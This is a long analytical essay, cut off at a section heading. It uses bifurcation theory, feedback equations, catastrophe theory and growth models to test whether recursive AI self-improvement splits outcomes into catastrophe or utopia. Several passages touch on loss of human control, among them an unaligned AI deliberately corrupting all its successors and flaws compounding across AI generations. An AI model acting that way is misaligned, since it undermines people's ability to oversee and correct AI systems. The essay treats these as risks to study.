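# Whether Recursive Self-Improvement Makes AI Outcomes Bimodal: An Assessment with Bifurcation Theory

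## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the use of AI in the research that produces more capable AI. Many people who expect AI to surpass human abilities also expect either a catastrophe, possibly human extinction, or something close to utopia, with little probability in between. A probability distribution with two separate peaks is bimodal, and people who expect two peaks often give RSI as the reason. Bifurcation theory is the mathematics of how a system's stable states appear, vanish or change as conditions change. It is well suited to checking that reasoning because some feedback loops sort their results into two groups but many do not.

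In the usual story, AI systems become good enough at AI research to build better AI systems, which build better ones still, until the process yields superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in practically every intellectual field. The outcome then depends on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims that people intend for it. On this view, humanity permanently loses its power if people fail at alignment, and if they succeed, they use the aligned AI to solve all their other problems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes this "all or nothing" view and argues against it. In *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction*, a blogger who also rejects the view draws it as a graph of how good the future will be, with one peak near 0% of the possible value and another near 100%. The blogger concedes that the graph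 is a caricature, closer to what circulates among readers of the web forum LessWrong than to any particular thinker's position.

People who hold this view tend to focus on one of the two outcomes. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an earlier essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, as an example of all-or-nothing thinking. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) wrote that if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". That describes only the bad peak. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a wide public, described both peaks in an interview with Coda Story. He said humanity will either "go extinct or suffer some comparably bad fate" or arrive at "some form of utopian condition". He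 compared the human condition to a ball rolling along a thin beam. The ball will probably fall off, but it is hard to predict on which side.

### Good's argument

The idea of a self-reinforcing rise in machine intelligence comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. His 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) sets out to build a mathematical treatment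 from this reasoning.

Ord points out that the argument relies on repetition, with one AI system creating a second, the second creating a third, and each being better at AI research than its predecessor. Good's premises make the first step plausible but don't establish how large the later ones would be. If each improvement were half as large as the one before, their total would never exceed twice the first, and growth would level off. Working out how large the steps must be for growth to take off requires growth equations, which Good did not provide.

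Good called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, on the condition that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Writers who quote him often omit the condition, but the documentary filmmaker James Barrat includes it in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. The explosion in Good's argument is a claim about speed, and it points in one direction only. The possibility of two outcomes, one good and one bad, comes from the separate question of whether the machine is docile.

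Good's change of mind illustrates how loosely the two parts are connected. In biographical notes from 1998, which Barrat obtained from Good's longtime assistant, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" in his opening sentence should read "extinction". He thought international competition made people unable to prevent the machines from taking over. His reason for moving from one end of the all-or-nothing view to the other had nothing to do with how machines design machines.

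Writers today differ in how strictly they use the term RSI. In *When AI builds itself*, published by the AI company Anthropic in 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reserve it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and they write that "we are not there yet". Ord applies it to everything from people doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it, even when the gains soon peter out. The wider usage suits a study of dynamics better, because a feedback loop exists as soon as AI makes AI research any faster. The important questions are then how strong the loop is and what limits it.

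### Three things called bimodality

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of AI going "really, really badly" and a 75% chance of it going "really, really well", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). The two figures add up to 100%, which leaves no probability for a middling future. This is a bimodal belief, meaning that the probabilities one person assigns to different outcomes have two peaks.

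A belief about AI outcomes can be bimodal without any feedback loop. Suppose someone thinks alignment is either easy or nearly impossible and cannot tell which. If it is easy, almost every path leads to a good future, and if it is nearly impossible, almost every path leads to a bad one. This person's probabilities have two peaks because they don't know how hard alignment is. But if history could run a thousand times from today, nearly every run would end the same way, because the difficulty of alignment would be the same in each.

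A process is bimodal if its results would fall into two groups when it ran many times with the same laws, companies and technical facts. Only accidents would differ between runs, such as which laboratory has an idea first or whether a safety test catches a fault. For the results to separate, something in the process has to turn small differences into large ones. This is the only kind of bimodality that bears directly on dynamics, and the argument from RSI depends on it. However, two groups can also form without feedback if the whole course of the process depends on one yes-or-no accident. Since nobody can rerun history, the evidence has to come from models, experiments small enough to repeat, and measurements of the loop's parts.

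Divided opinion is also different from bimodal outcomes. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%, and that Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%. In *The Problem*, the research leadership of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads, puts the chance of extinction at upward of 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. On a chart, these estimates would form one cluster near the bottom and another near the top.

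That pattern reflects disagreement about how likely one bad outcome is, and it gives no evidence about whether middling outcomes are possible. If everyone gave extinction and utopia a 50% chance each, every belief would be bimodal and there would be no disagreement. The published figures are also hard to compare. Hinton's is for extinction, Amodei's is for things going very badly, and MIRI's assumes that governments do not step in. Individuals' estimates also vary. MIRI quotes Hinton giving a 10% chance of extinction within twenty years on one occasion and, in April 2024, putting the existential threat above 50%.

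### Speed, control and value

"Outcome", like "bimodal", is ambiguous. It can refer to the speed of capability growth (how fast AI systems improve), human control (whether people can still direct, correct and shut down those systems), or the value of the future (how good it is for those who live in it). The all-or-nothing story combines all three: AI improves quickly, people then either keep or lose control, and the future turns out either extremely good or disastrous.

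Ord models growth alone, but he lists ways in which speed could affect control. RSI may speed up AI capabilities more than it speeds up safety research or society's ability to respond. A single unaligned AI system could deliberately corrupt all its successors. Larger jumps between releases would remove the chance to learn from systems of intermediate power, and a lead of a few months over a rival could become decisive. These are reasons to think that RSI makes loss of control more likely, but showing that the distribution of outcomes has two peaks would take a further argument.

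The distributions of capability growth and value can have different numbers of peaks. *Five Worlds of AI*, by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, describes two futures, Futurama and AI-Dystopia, that rest on similar technical assumptions. In both, AI brings about a revolution on the scale of the industrial one. In Futurama, people use it to reduce poverty and give more of humanity access to healthcare and education. In AI-Dystopia, governments and corporations use it for surveillance, and it destroys jobs on a massive scale while enriching a tiny elite. If these were the only two possible futures, the distribution of capability growth would have one peak and the distribution of value would have two. Human control in the narrow sense would also have one peak, since people direct the machines in both futures, though very few people do in AI-Dystopia. Aaronson and Barak add that some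 observers might describe as Futurama the same future that others describe as AI-Dystopia. The number of peaks in value therefore depends partly on who evaluates the futures. This is separate from the philosophical thesis that the value of the future is close to all-or-nothing.

Even if the speed of AI progress is bimodal, other outcomes may have a single peak. Progress might either stall or run away, and daily life might still change at a similar pace for years in both cases. Favaro and Clark explain why in their account of full RSI for Anthropic: more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use, or make elections happen earlier than a constitution allows. They are least certain about alignment under full RSI. They think AI systems might find solutions that people have not, or small flaws might compound from one generation of AI systems to the next until people lose control.

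### The vocabulary of dynamics

A thin plastic ruler is enough to introduce the terms needed for the rest of the analysis. Suppose a person stands it between two palms and gently presses its ends together.

The *state* of a system is its condition at a given moment. The ruler's state can be described by one number, how far its middle has moved sideways from the straight line. An *equilibrium* is a state the system stays in unless something disturbs it, and a *stable state*, or attractor, is an equilibrium the system returns to after a small disturbance. Under gentle pressure, the straight ruler is in a stable state because it straightens again after a flick. A *parameter*, such as the pressure of the palms, is a condition that someone sets from outside or that changes slowly compared with the system.

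If you press harder, the straight shape stops being stable at a critical pressure. A perfectly straight, undisturbed ruler could in principle stay as it is, but the slightest nudge now grows until the ruler bows to the left or right. Mathematicians call such a change in the number or stability of equilibria a *bifurcation*. The ruler is now *bistable*, because it has two stable states under the same pressure. Each state has a *basin of attraction*, the set of starting points from which the system ends up there. A ruler that leans to either side settles on that side, so the straight shape is the border between the two basins. Bostrom's beam is the same kind of border. His image relies on the two assumptions in dispute, that the ball cannot rest on the beam and that it has only two places to land.

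The ruler bows because of feedback. Once its middle has moved a little to one side, the pressure on the ends gains leverage and bends it further, which increases the leverage. *Feedback gain* is the strength of this reinforcement. In RSI, it is how much an improvement in AI raises the rate of further improvement. *Damping* here means anything that weakens the loop as it runs, though engineers normally use the word only for friction. In the ruler, damping comes from the plastic's resistance to bending and from the bow itself, which relieves some of the pressure that caused it. In AI research, it comes from harder problems, scarce computing power and human review. Favaro and Clark report that human code review became a new bottleneck at Anthropic once AI systems had increased the amount of code.

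Two stable states can exist only if both forces are present. If damping were always stronger, the ruler would stay straight. If damping never became strong enough to stop the bending, the ruler would snap instead of settling into a bow. The same condition applies to Good's explosion, because a capability that keeps rising is not in equilibrium. Either growth has to level off, as Ord thinks it probably would at some upper limit, or the stable states have to be states of something else that can settle, such as who is in control.

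The last term is *hysteresis*, or dependence on history. If a finger pushes the middle of the left-bowed ruler to the right, the ruler gives a little at first and would spring back if released. At a certain force it snaps over to the right, and it stays there after the finger is removed, even though every force on it is the same as before the push. Getting it back takes a push the other way. If human control over AI behaved like this and was lost because safeguards were removed, restoring those safeguards would not be enough to regain it, although a larger effort might succeed. Extinction is a harsher case because no later effort can undo it.

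## When positive feedback produces two outcomes

The pressed ruler settles into one of two shapes because feedback bends it and the plastic then stops the bending. Not every feedback loop sorts its results into two groups, even when the feedback is strong. Arguments that RSI leads to two outcomes often assume that every strong loop does, and two short equations show why that is wrong.

### Two loops compared

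Imagine a town where a new messaging service spreads by recommendation. Let x be the number of users, in thousands. Users leave at a rate equal to x itself, which means that damping has a strength of 1. They also recruit other people, and g, the feedback gain, is the strength of that recruitment. If one recommendation is enough to win someone over, recruitment is at first proportional to the number of users and then levels off as the town runs short of people to recruit:

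dx/dt = gx/(1 + x) − x

The left side is the rate at which x changes. It is zero at the equilibria, x = 0 and x = g − 1. The number of users can't be negative, so the equilibrium at g − 1 only matters when g is above 1.

An equilibrium is stable if the slope of the right side with respect to x is negative there, because small disturbances then shrink. If the slope is positive, they grow. Here the slope is g/(1 + x)² − 1. At x = 0 it equals g − 1, so an unused service stays unused when g is below 1 but grows from a handful of users when g is above 1. At x = g − 1 the slope is 1/g − 1, which is negative whenever g is above 1, so that equilibrium is stable.

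The loop therefore has a threshold at g = 1 but only one stable state on either side of it. The two equilibria cross at the threshold and exchange stability, so this is a transcritical bifurcation. Han van der Maas (2024), in the Santa Fe Institute's *Complex systems research in Psychology*, gives the standard equation as dX/dt = aX − X², and the town's equation has nearly that form when x is small. The level at which the service settles changes continuously as g passes the threshold, and it is 0.1 when g is 1.1 and 1.5 when g is 2.5. Raising g to 100 would make the service very popular, but every launch at that value would still settle at the same level.

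Now suppose people join only after two separate recommendations. While users are few, doubling their number quadruples the chance that someone hears from two of them, so recruitment starts out proportional to x²:

dx/dt = gx²/(1 + x²) − x

Zero is again an equilibrium. Any others must satisfy x² − gx + 1 = 0, which gives x = (g ± √(g² − 4))/2. These are real numbers only if g is at least 2. At g = 2.5 they are 0.5 and 2. The slope is now 2gx/(1 + x²)² − 1, which is −1 at x = 0, +0.6 at x = 0.5 and −0.6 at x = 2. The service therefore has stable states at 0 and 2, and the unstable point at 0.5 separates their basins, so a launch with 400 users fails and one with 600 grows to 2,000.

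| Feedback gain g | Stable states if one recommendation is enough | Stable states if people need two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 and 2 (border at 0.5) |
| 5 | 4 | 0 and 4.79 (border at 0.21) |

The equilibria at the border and at the top meet at x = 1 when g = 2 and vanish when g is lower, which is called a saddle-node bifurcation. If g drifts down from 2.5, the service shrinks gradually from x = 2 to x = 1, then collapses to zero once g falls below 2. Zero is still stable at g = 2.5, so returning g to that value doesn't revive the service, an effect called hysteresis. By contrast, in the town where one recommendation is enough, a few remaining users would rebuild the whole network.

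A stronger gain lowers the border but never brings it to zero, so raising g alone cannot start the service, but a large enough steady trickle of people who join without a recommendation can. At g = 2.5, once the trickle exceeds about 0.105, the low state disappears in another saddle-node bifurcation, and the number of users jumps from about 0.2 to about 2.2. When the trickle stops, the number settles at 2. With g between about 1.54 and 2, a trickle could still cause a jump, but the number of users would fall back to 0 after the trickle stopped. *Network switches and their role in circadian clocks* describes the same effect in a protein that stimulates its own production. If the feedback is strong enough, the switch stays on after the stimulus is gone.

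### Steepness and damping

When losses are proportional to x, a positive equilibrium is stable if a 1% rise in x raises recruitment by less than 1%, and unstable if it raises it by more. In the town where one recommendation is enough, a 1% rise in x raises recruitment by 1/(1 + x)%, which is below 1% for any positive x. Two stable states need an unstable one between them, so this town can't have two for any value of g. In the town where people need two recommendations, the increase is 2/(1 + x²)%. This is 1.6% at the border and 0.4% at the upper state, so the border is unstable and the upper state is stable.

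Cell biologists call a step that amplifies percentage changes in this way ultrasensitive. According to *Ultrasensitive response motifs*, a review of signalling inside cells, bistability generally requires a positive feedback loop, or a loop of two negative links, which has the same effect, with an ultrasensitive step somewhere in the loop. Such steps can be very steep. In the model of cellular hydrogen peroxide in *Origins of Ultrasensitivity and Complex Signaling Dynamics of Cellular Hydrogen Peroxide*, a 1% change in the input of one arm can change its output by about 8.5%. *Robust Network Topologies for Generating Switch-Like Cellular Responses* compared many simulated networks and found that positive feedback through gene regulation alone could not make a system bistable. In each of the 100 most robust networks, one molecule activated another, which raised production of the first. That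 design works only if the activation step is ultrasensitive.

So bistability needs feedback that is weak at low levels, steep in the middle and damped at the top. If the feedback isn't weak at low levels, the low state is unstable and every run climbs, as in the town where one recommendation is enough. If nothing limits the feedback at the top, there is no upper state. Replacing x²/(1 + x²) with x² gives dx/dt = gx² − x, in which there are always more people to recruit. With g = 2.5, a launch below 0.4 still dies out. Above 0.4 the number of users grows without limit, and from a start of 1 it reaches infinity after about half a unit of time. If the losses are also removed, this happens from any start above zero.

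Damping that changes with x can also meet the condition, even without steep feedback. In general, the condition depends on whether gains or losses respond more, in percentage terms, to a rise in x. The classic case is the spruce budworm, an insect that strips millions of hectares of forest every 30 to 40 years. Its population grows without any steep step, and predators hold it down. But predators can eat only so many budworms, so once the insects are numerous enough, each one is less likely to be eaten. Van der Maas gives a rescaled version of the model, dx/dt = rx(1 − x/q) − x²/(1 + x²). With r = 0.5 and q = 10, the population settles at about 0.7 or about 7.3, and the border between them is at 2.

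Human review has limited capacity, as Anthropic found when AI systems increased the amount of code its staff had to check. If reviewers can catch only a fixed number of faults a week, damping weakens relative to the amount of work as that work grows, and moderate feedback might then be enough to produce two stable states. Whether it is enough depends on the shapes of the feedback and damping curves. Anyone arguing that RSI leads to two outcomes therefore has to address those shapes, not only the strength of the feedback.

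### Two peaks from a change of scale

Evidence about outcomes usually comes as a distribution, and two peaks in it don't necessarily mean two stable states, because a change of units can create two peaks from one. For example, suppose a quantity L follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a variance of σ². The logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−L)), is an S-shaped curve that converts any value of L to a number between 0 and 1. If L is the log-odds of an event, meaning the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance that it happens to the chance that it doesn't, then p is the event's probability.

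The peaks and troughs in the distribution of p lie where L = σ² tanh(L/2). One solution is always L = 0, where p = 50%. The function tanh(L/2) has a slope of ½ at zero and flattens out on both sides, so there are two other solutions only if σ²/2 is greater than 1. The distribution therefore has one peak, at 50%, when the variance is 2 or less, and a dip at 50% with a peak on each side when the variance is more than 2. At a variance of 4, the peaks are near 2% and 98% and are almost twice as high as the curve at 50%.

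This example has no feedback, and nothing in it changes over time. The peaks appear because the logistic curve is nearly flat at its ends. It maps every value of L above 3 into the narrow band of probabilities above 95%, so values pile up there. With a variance of 4, about 73% of the distribution lies between 10% and 90%. A distribution can therefore have two peaks and still have most of its probability between them, so someone who argues that middling outcomes are unlikely has to check the area under the middle of the curve as well as the number of peaks.

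The same issue came up in an online discussion of a poll on the chance that AI causes human extinction. Answers clustered in the lowest and highest of four bands, and the person who posted them concluded that people were estimating the risk by fundamentally different methods. A commenter replied that only the two end bands are infinitely wide on a log-odds scale. A single broad bell curve, centered on a probability of about 8% with a standard deviation of about 5 units of log-odds, fitted the answers well, so the commenter saw no evidence of two groups.

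Log-odds is not necessarily the correct scale, because a person deciding whether to buy insurance cares about probabilities, and the answers did pile up at the ends of the probability scale. The number of peaks depends on the scale, and outcomes can pile up in the same way at the ends of a scale from 0% to 100% of the possible value of the future.

Unlike the number of peaks, the number of stable states in a system without noise stays the same under any smooth and reversible change of units. If a town has two stable numbers of users, it also has two stable percentages of residents who use the service. The statistician Loren Cobb devised a way of fitting models to noisy data that matches peaks in the distribution to stable states and dips to unstable ones. Wagenmakers and colleagues (2005), in *Transformation: Invariant stochastic catastrophe theory*, pointed out that this correspondence breaks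 down when the units change. They fix this by multiplying the distribution by a function that describes how strong the noise is at each point on the scale. The product doesn't depend on the units, but estimating it requires data on how the system moves over time, in particular how often it crosses each level, which a single survey of final outcomes doesn't provide.

### Two peaks from noise

Random fluctuations can also produce two peaks that no change of units explains. In *Multiple Transcription Factor Binding Sites Can Lead to Noise-Induced Bistability*, To and Maheshri studied a gene that is switched on by the protein it makes. Models without noise had led many biologists to think that such a loop needs steep, switch-like feedback to be bistable. To and Maheshri built a loop with linear feedback in budding yeast. Equations without noise predicted a single state, but the cells still fell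 into two groups, with the gene mostly on in one and mostly off in the other.

The effect depended on two details. The DNA that controls the gene had several places for the protein to attach, which made production irregular, and the protein was short-lived, so its level followed those irregularities instead of averaging them out. Chance split the cells into two groups without nonlinear feedback. *Nonlatching positive feedback enables robust bimodality by decoupling expression noise* describes a related mechanism in HIV. The virus's genetic switch flips on and off at random, and one of its proteins, Tat, acts on that flipping to create separate on and off groups of infected cells.

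Two peaks of this kind depend on the size of the noise. In the model of gene regulation in *Bivalent chromatin as a therapeutic target in cancer*, some settings gave two peaks in a system of size 200, but the peaks merged as the system grew and fluctuations averaged out. If a handful of companies do most of the world's AI development, chance events at one of them may not average out. Repeated runs of history could then produce two groups of outcomes even if AI research had no tipping point. Looking for a critical value of some parameter and trying to stay below it would then be a mistake, because there might not be one.

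### One peak from two stable states

The opposite mistake is to see one peak and rule out bistability. In the town where people need two recommendations, with g = 2.5, suppose the number of users at launch varies around 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Only about one launch in 160 starts below the border at 0.5. Nearly all launches end at 2, and an observer who saw a few dozen would probably conclude that the service always succeeds. If the average is closer to the border, at 0.6, with the same equation and standard deviation, 31% of launches fail and the two groups are obvious.

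Bistability makes repeated runs of history end in two groups only if AI development has two stable states and is close enough to the border between them for accidents to decide which one it reaches. Yudkowsky and Soares think catastrophe is nearly certain with current methods. Someone who agrees could accept that there are two stable states and still expect a single peak in outcomes, because they think nearly every run starts in the bad basin.

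### Catastrophe flags

In mathematics, a catastrophe is a sudden jump that follows from a smooth change in conditions, whether or not it is harmful. Because no single observation proves that a system can jump in this way, the physicist Robert Gilmore listed eight signs, called catastrophe flags. Five concern the system's states: sudden jumps, bimodality (or more than two peaks), inaccessible middle values, divergence and hysteresis. The other three appear near a bifurcation: unusually large fluctuations, unusually large responses to small disturbances, and critical slowing down, which is the slower recovery that early-warning indicators rely on. Van der Maas treats the list as a standard of proof for psychology and gives an experiment or a dataset for each of the first five.

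A sudden jump is the most striking flag for a bifurcation, but also one of the weakest. A patient who was gradually coming off antidepressants, without knowing when the dose fell, filled in a depression questionnaire every week, and statistical analysis found an abrupt rise in symptoms at week 18. But a single stable state that moves quickly can leave the same record as a jump between two stable states. Telling them apart would require holding the conditions fixed halfway through the change. If the single stable state were only moving quickly, the system would stay at the intermediate value, whereas a system that had passed a bifurcation would keep moving until it reached another stable state. A steep rise in AI capability is therefore weak evidence of a bifurcation, and the steepness may also depend on how capability is measured.

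Bimodality has the advantage that one round of measurements can reveal it. When researchers asked children aged five to eight to predict how high water would rise when poured into a wider glass, the answers formed two clear groups. Van der Maas regards bimodality as necessary but not sufficient, because a rapid acceleration also leaves few observations in the middle. He has often looked for bimodality in how children learn arithmetic, found nothing convincing, and rethought his hypothesis as a result. But bimodality is necessary only if the sample covers both basins, as the launches around 1.0 show, and a large group of children at different stages probably does.

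The remaining flags are less likely to appear without a bifurcation. One is inaccessibility, which means that the system can't stay at a middle value even when someone tries to hold it there. Dutilh and colleagues tested this with a game in which people had to decide quickly whether strings of letters were words. Players earned the most for getting as close as possible to 75% correct. If speed and accuracy traded off smoothly, players could have aimed for 75% directly, but they switched back and forth between fast guessing, which gives about 50%, and careful answering, which gives nearly 100%.

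Divergence means that one group splits into two as some condition strengthens, just as the ruler's straight shape gives way to two possible bows under greater pressure. In survey data on attitudes to military demobilization that Stouffer and colleagues published in 1949, people who didn't feel strongly about the question formed a single bell curve, and people with stronger feelings formed two camps. Strength of feeling corresponds to the pressure on the ruler. The data come from different people at one time, so they don't show opinions splitting as feelings strengthen.

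To test for hysteresis, an experimenter slowly raises and then lowers a condition and checks whether the jumps come at different points. Ploeger and colleagues did this with pairs of lights that flash in opposite corners of a rectangle. Viewers see the lights move either vertically or horizontally, depending on the rectangle's proportions. As the proportions changed, viewers kept seeing the same direction of motion for longer than they would have if only the current proportions mattered. To rule out the possibility that viewers were just slow to report a change, the researchers varied the length of the trials and asked for a response only after each one had ended.

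Van der Maas considers the combination of hysteresis and an inaccessible middle convincing. Acceleration along a single stable state produces neither. Both tests require controlling the conditions and repeating the trial, which an experimenter can do with flashing lights and perhaps with a small group of AI agents. But nobody can raise and then lower the feedback in the world's AI research to see whether the research retraces its path.

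### The dispute over catastrophe theory

This standard of proof is strict partly because an earlier generation did without one. In the early 1970s the French mathematician René Thom and his British colleague Christopher Zeeman made catastrophe theory famous as a general account of sudden change. Thom classified the basic forms that a jump can take, and Zeeman applied them to society. Most applications used the cusp, which describes one state under two conditions:

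dx/dt = a + bx − x³

The splitting factor b determines whether there can be two stable states, and the normal factor a tilts the system toward one of them. For the ruler, b is the pressure on the ends and a is a sideways push. Two stable states exist when 4b³ is greater than 27a². Shocklab's *Imperfect Bifurcations and Catastrophes*, a set of course notes, holds a at 1 and lowers b. A little below b = 2, the lower state vanishes and the system jumps to the upper state, at about 1.6. Raising b again doesn't return the system to the lower state.

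Zeeman fitted this form to aggression in dogs, war, stock market crashes and prison riots. For the riots, he used 1972 records from Gartree Prison in England. He measured "alienation" by adding up punishments and segregation, and "tension" by adding up sickness, applications to the governor and welfare visits. He then interpreted the scattered points as a cusp. Critics said the study's variables were arbitrary and its statistics poor. Rosser (2003), in *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics*, is sympathetic to the theory but agrees with most of this criticism.

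The mathematicians Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann attacked applied catastrophe theory in *Nature* in 1977. They allowed that the theory might have legitimate uses in physics and engineering, but argued that in other fields its models made no testable predictions, researchers could move the cusp wherever it suited them, and nobody could determine whether the data fitted. Sussmann and Zahler (1978) used a model of war by Isnard and Zeeman as their main example in *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences*, and concluded that such models are "only a restatement of the fact that discontinuities exist".

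Other objections concerned the mathematics. The theory assumes that a system always moves downhill on a landscape (mathematicians call it a potential) whose valleys are the stable states. Any system with a single variable, including both versions of the town, has such a landscape, but many systems with several interacting variables don't. The landscape may change only through the conditions in the model, so time can't be one of them, although many applications treated it as one. The basic forms that Thom classified are also only a small part of all possible bifurcations. A model of AI with several interacting quantities, such as capability, safety work and regulation, has the same problems, and it may cycle or wander instead of settling into a valley.

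Defenders answered in *Science*, *Nature* and later *Behavioral Science*, where Oliva and Capdeville complained in 1980 that critics were rejecting the good in the theory along with the bad. The exchange in *Nature* continued into 1978 with a further note from Zahler, *Catastrophe theory reply*. Thom himself wrote in 1983 that the main criticism, that the models were inadequate in practice, had been "in essence well founded", but he defended the theory as a way of understanding and classifying phenomena. *Catastrophe theory and its critics*, a later philosophical defense, also concedes that the theory's practical results are limited.

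Zeeman's 1974 model of the stock market has lasted better than the other targets of the attack. It has two kinds of trader. Fundamentalists buy when a share costs less than it is worth and sell when it costs more, while chartists follow the trend. A market of fundamentalists is stable, but prices can jump when there are enough chartists. Zahler and Sussmann called the model unscientific because chartists don't have rational expectations, meaning that they don't make the best possible use of available information. Most financial economists of the time would have sympathized. After US share prices fell 22% on October 19, 1987, models with several kinds of trader became respectable, and Rosser calls the old objection ridiculous. The episode suggests that Zeeman's model held up because it described who pushes prices up and who pulls them back, while the prison study described no comparable mechanism.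 It doesn't prove that Zeeman's cusp is right.

Van der Maas argues that better methods have since answered most of the criticism. The flags provide testable predictions, and Cobb's method lets researchers compare a cusp with an ordinary linear model on the same data. He also points out that critics sometimes said the models contradict the data, which would be impossible if the models were untestable. His answer is persuasive for psychology, where researchers can question hundreds of people and measure the conditions as well as the response. It helps less with a process that happens once. Cobb's method also needs independent observations, and it relies on peaks, so it is subject to the problem of units that Wagenmakers and colleagues identified.

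Van der Maas's distinction between mechanistic and phenomenological models is more useful here. In a mechanistic model, such as the budworm model, researchers write down how the parts behave and find that two stable states follow. In a phenomenological model, they assume the cusp and then look for variables to attach to it. He accepts the second approach as a starting point in psychology but considers it less convincing and wants more work on mechanisms.

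Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, applies the phenomenological approach to AI. In the model, an AI system has a state x, which might be its degree of misalignment, and a parameter α, which might be computing power, autonomy or the strength of an attack. The system stays near a safe state until α passes a critical value, then jumps to a distant, harmful one. Perrier derives a link between the chance of crossing this threshold and the chance of extreme damage, but does not measure x or α, or test for any of the flags.

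The equations don't produce the jump either. Perrier's working example is a landscape with the formula V = x³ − αx. It has one valley when α is positive and none when α is negative, so the harmful state that the system is supposed to end up in has to be added separately. Extreme damage requires another assumption, that the new state gets farther away as α falls toward zero. In the formula, the distance shrinks instead, in proportion to the square root of α. Perrier fairly presents the results as conditional on someone finding such a relationship in real AI systems. But as evidence that AI has two stable states, the paper is open to the objection that Sussmann and Zahler made in 1978, because it assumes the discontinuity it would need to explain.

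## Mathematical models of AI improving AI

Perrier's model assumes a jump without specifying its cause. Other researchers start from the mechanism, writing and solving equations for how the capability of current AI affects the pace of research. Nearly all of these models describe only how fast capability grows, not whether people keep control or how good the future is. Researchers can still use them to answer the narrower question of whether RSI alone would split the possible courses of AI development into two groups.

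### Power-law growth

The simplest model has one variable, A, for the capability of AI systems. It assumes that A grows at a rate proportional to a power of itself:

dA/dt = cA^p

The constant c sets the pace, and the exponent p describes the strength of the feedback. If p is 0, there is no feedback and A rises in a straight line. If p is between 0 and 1, A grows faster than a straight line, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. If p is 1, A grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year. If p is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises with A, and A reaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity.

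From a starting value A₀, the singularity comes after a time of A₀^(1−p)/(c(p − 1)). Anbar Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, show that this expression is also an upper limit on the waiting time for any process that grows at least as fast as the power law. Here are the results when A starts at 1 and c is 0.5 a year:

| Exponent p | A after 10 years | Years until A reaches a million |
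|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 million |
| 0.5 | 12 | 4,000 |
| 0.9 | 58 | 60 |
| 1 | 148 | 28 |
| 1.1 | 1,024 | 15 |
| 1.5 | infinite from year 4 | 4 |
| 2 | infinite from year 2 | 2 |

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. As physicists often do, he treats a singularity as a sign that the model omits something that must become dominant before the singularity is reached. The equation could still describe growth well across many orders of magnitude before it fails.

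### Research that gets harder

Economists use a similar equation for technology as a whole, with a correction for the fact that good ideas get harder to find. The standard form comes from a 1995 paper by Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated effort, since twice as many researchers working at once usually make less than twice the progress. The exponent β is above 0 because researchers use up the easiest ideas first. The exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so percentage growth slows down if the number of researchers is fixed. Jones argued that past growth was steadily exponential because the number of researchers had itself grown exponentially.

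The result changes if AI systems do the research. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose companies run their AI researchers on a fixed stock of computing power, C. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λA^(1+λ−β)

The exponent is now above 1 whenever λ is greater than β. Economists call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the returns are 1.2 and the exponent is 1.1. If β is 0.7 instead, the returns are about 0.86 and the exponent is 0.9.

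Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains how to infer which side of the threshold applies: software quality must have grown faster in the past than the research inputs that went into it. Some historical estimates put the returns between 1.2 and 1.9, with wide uncertainty, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

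*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the equation to an economy with several research sectors. Progress in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth accelerates if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns, so software research doesn't have to pass the threshold by itself. In the paper's simulation, full automation of software research plus 5% automation in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. The process is slower if there are tasks AI can't do, but the singularity still occurs if automation spreads quickly enough.

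In much of this work, A stands for efficiency, so the equations describe a growing number of AI researchers rather than more intelligent ones. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and points out that nobody has yet modelled an explosion of intelligence itself. He regards the efficiency models as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors smarter.

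### The comparison with a nuclear pile

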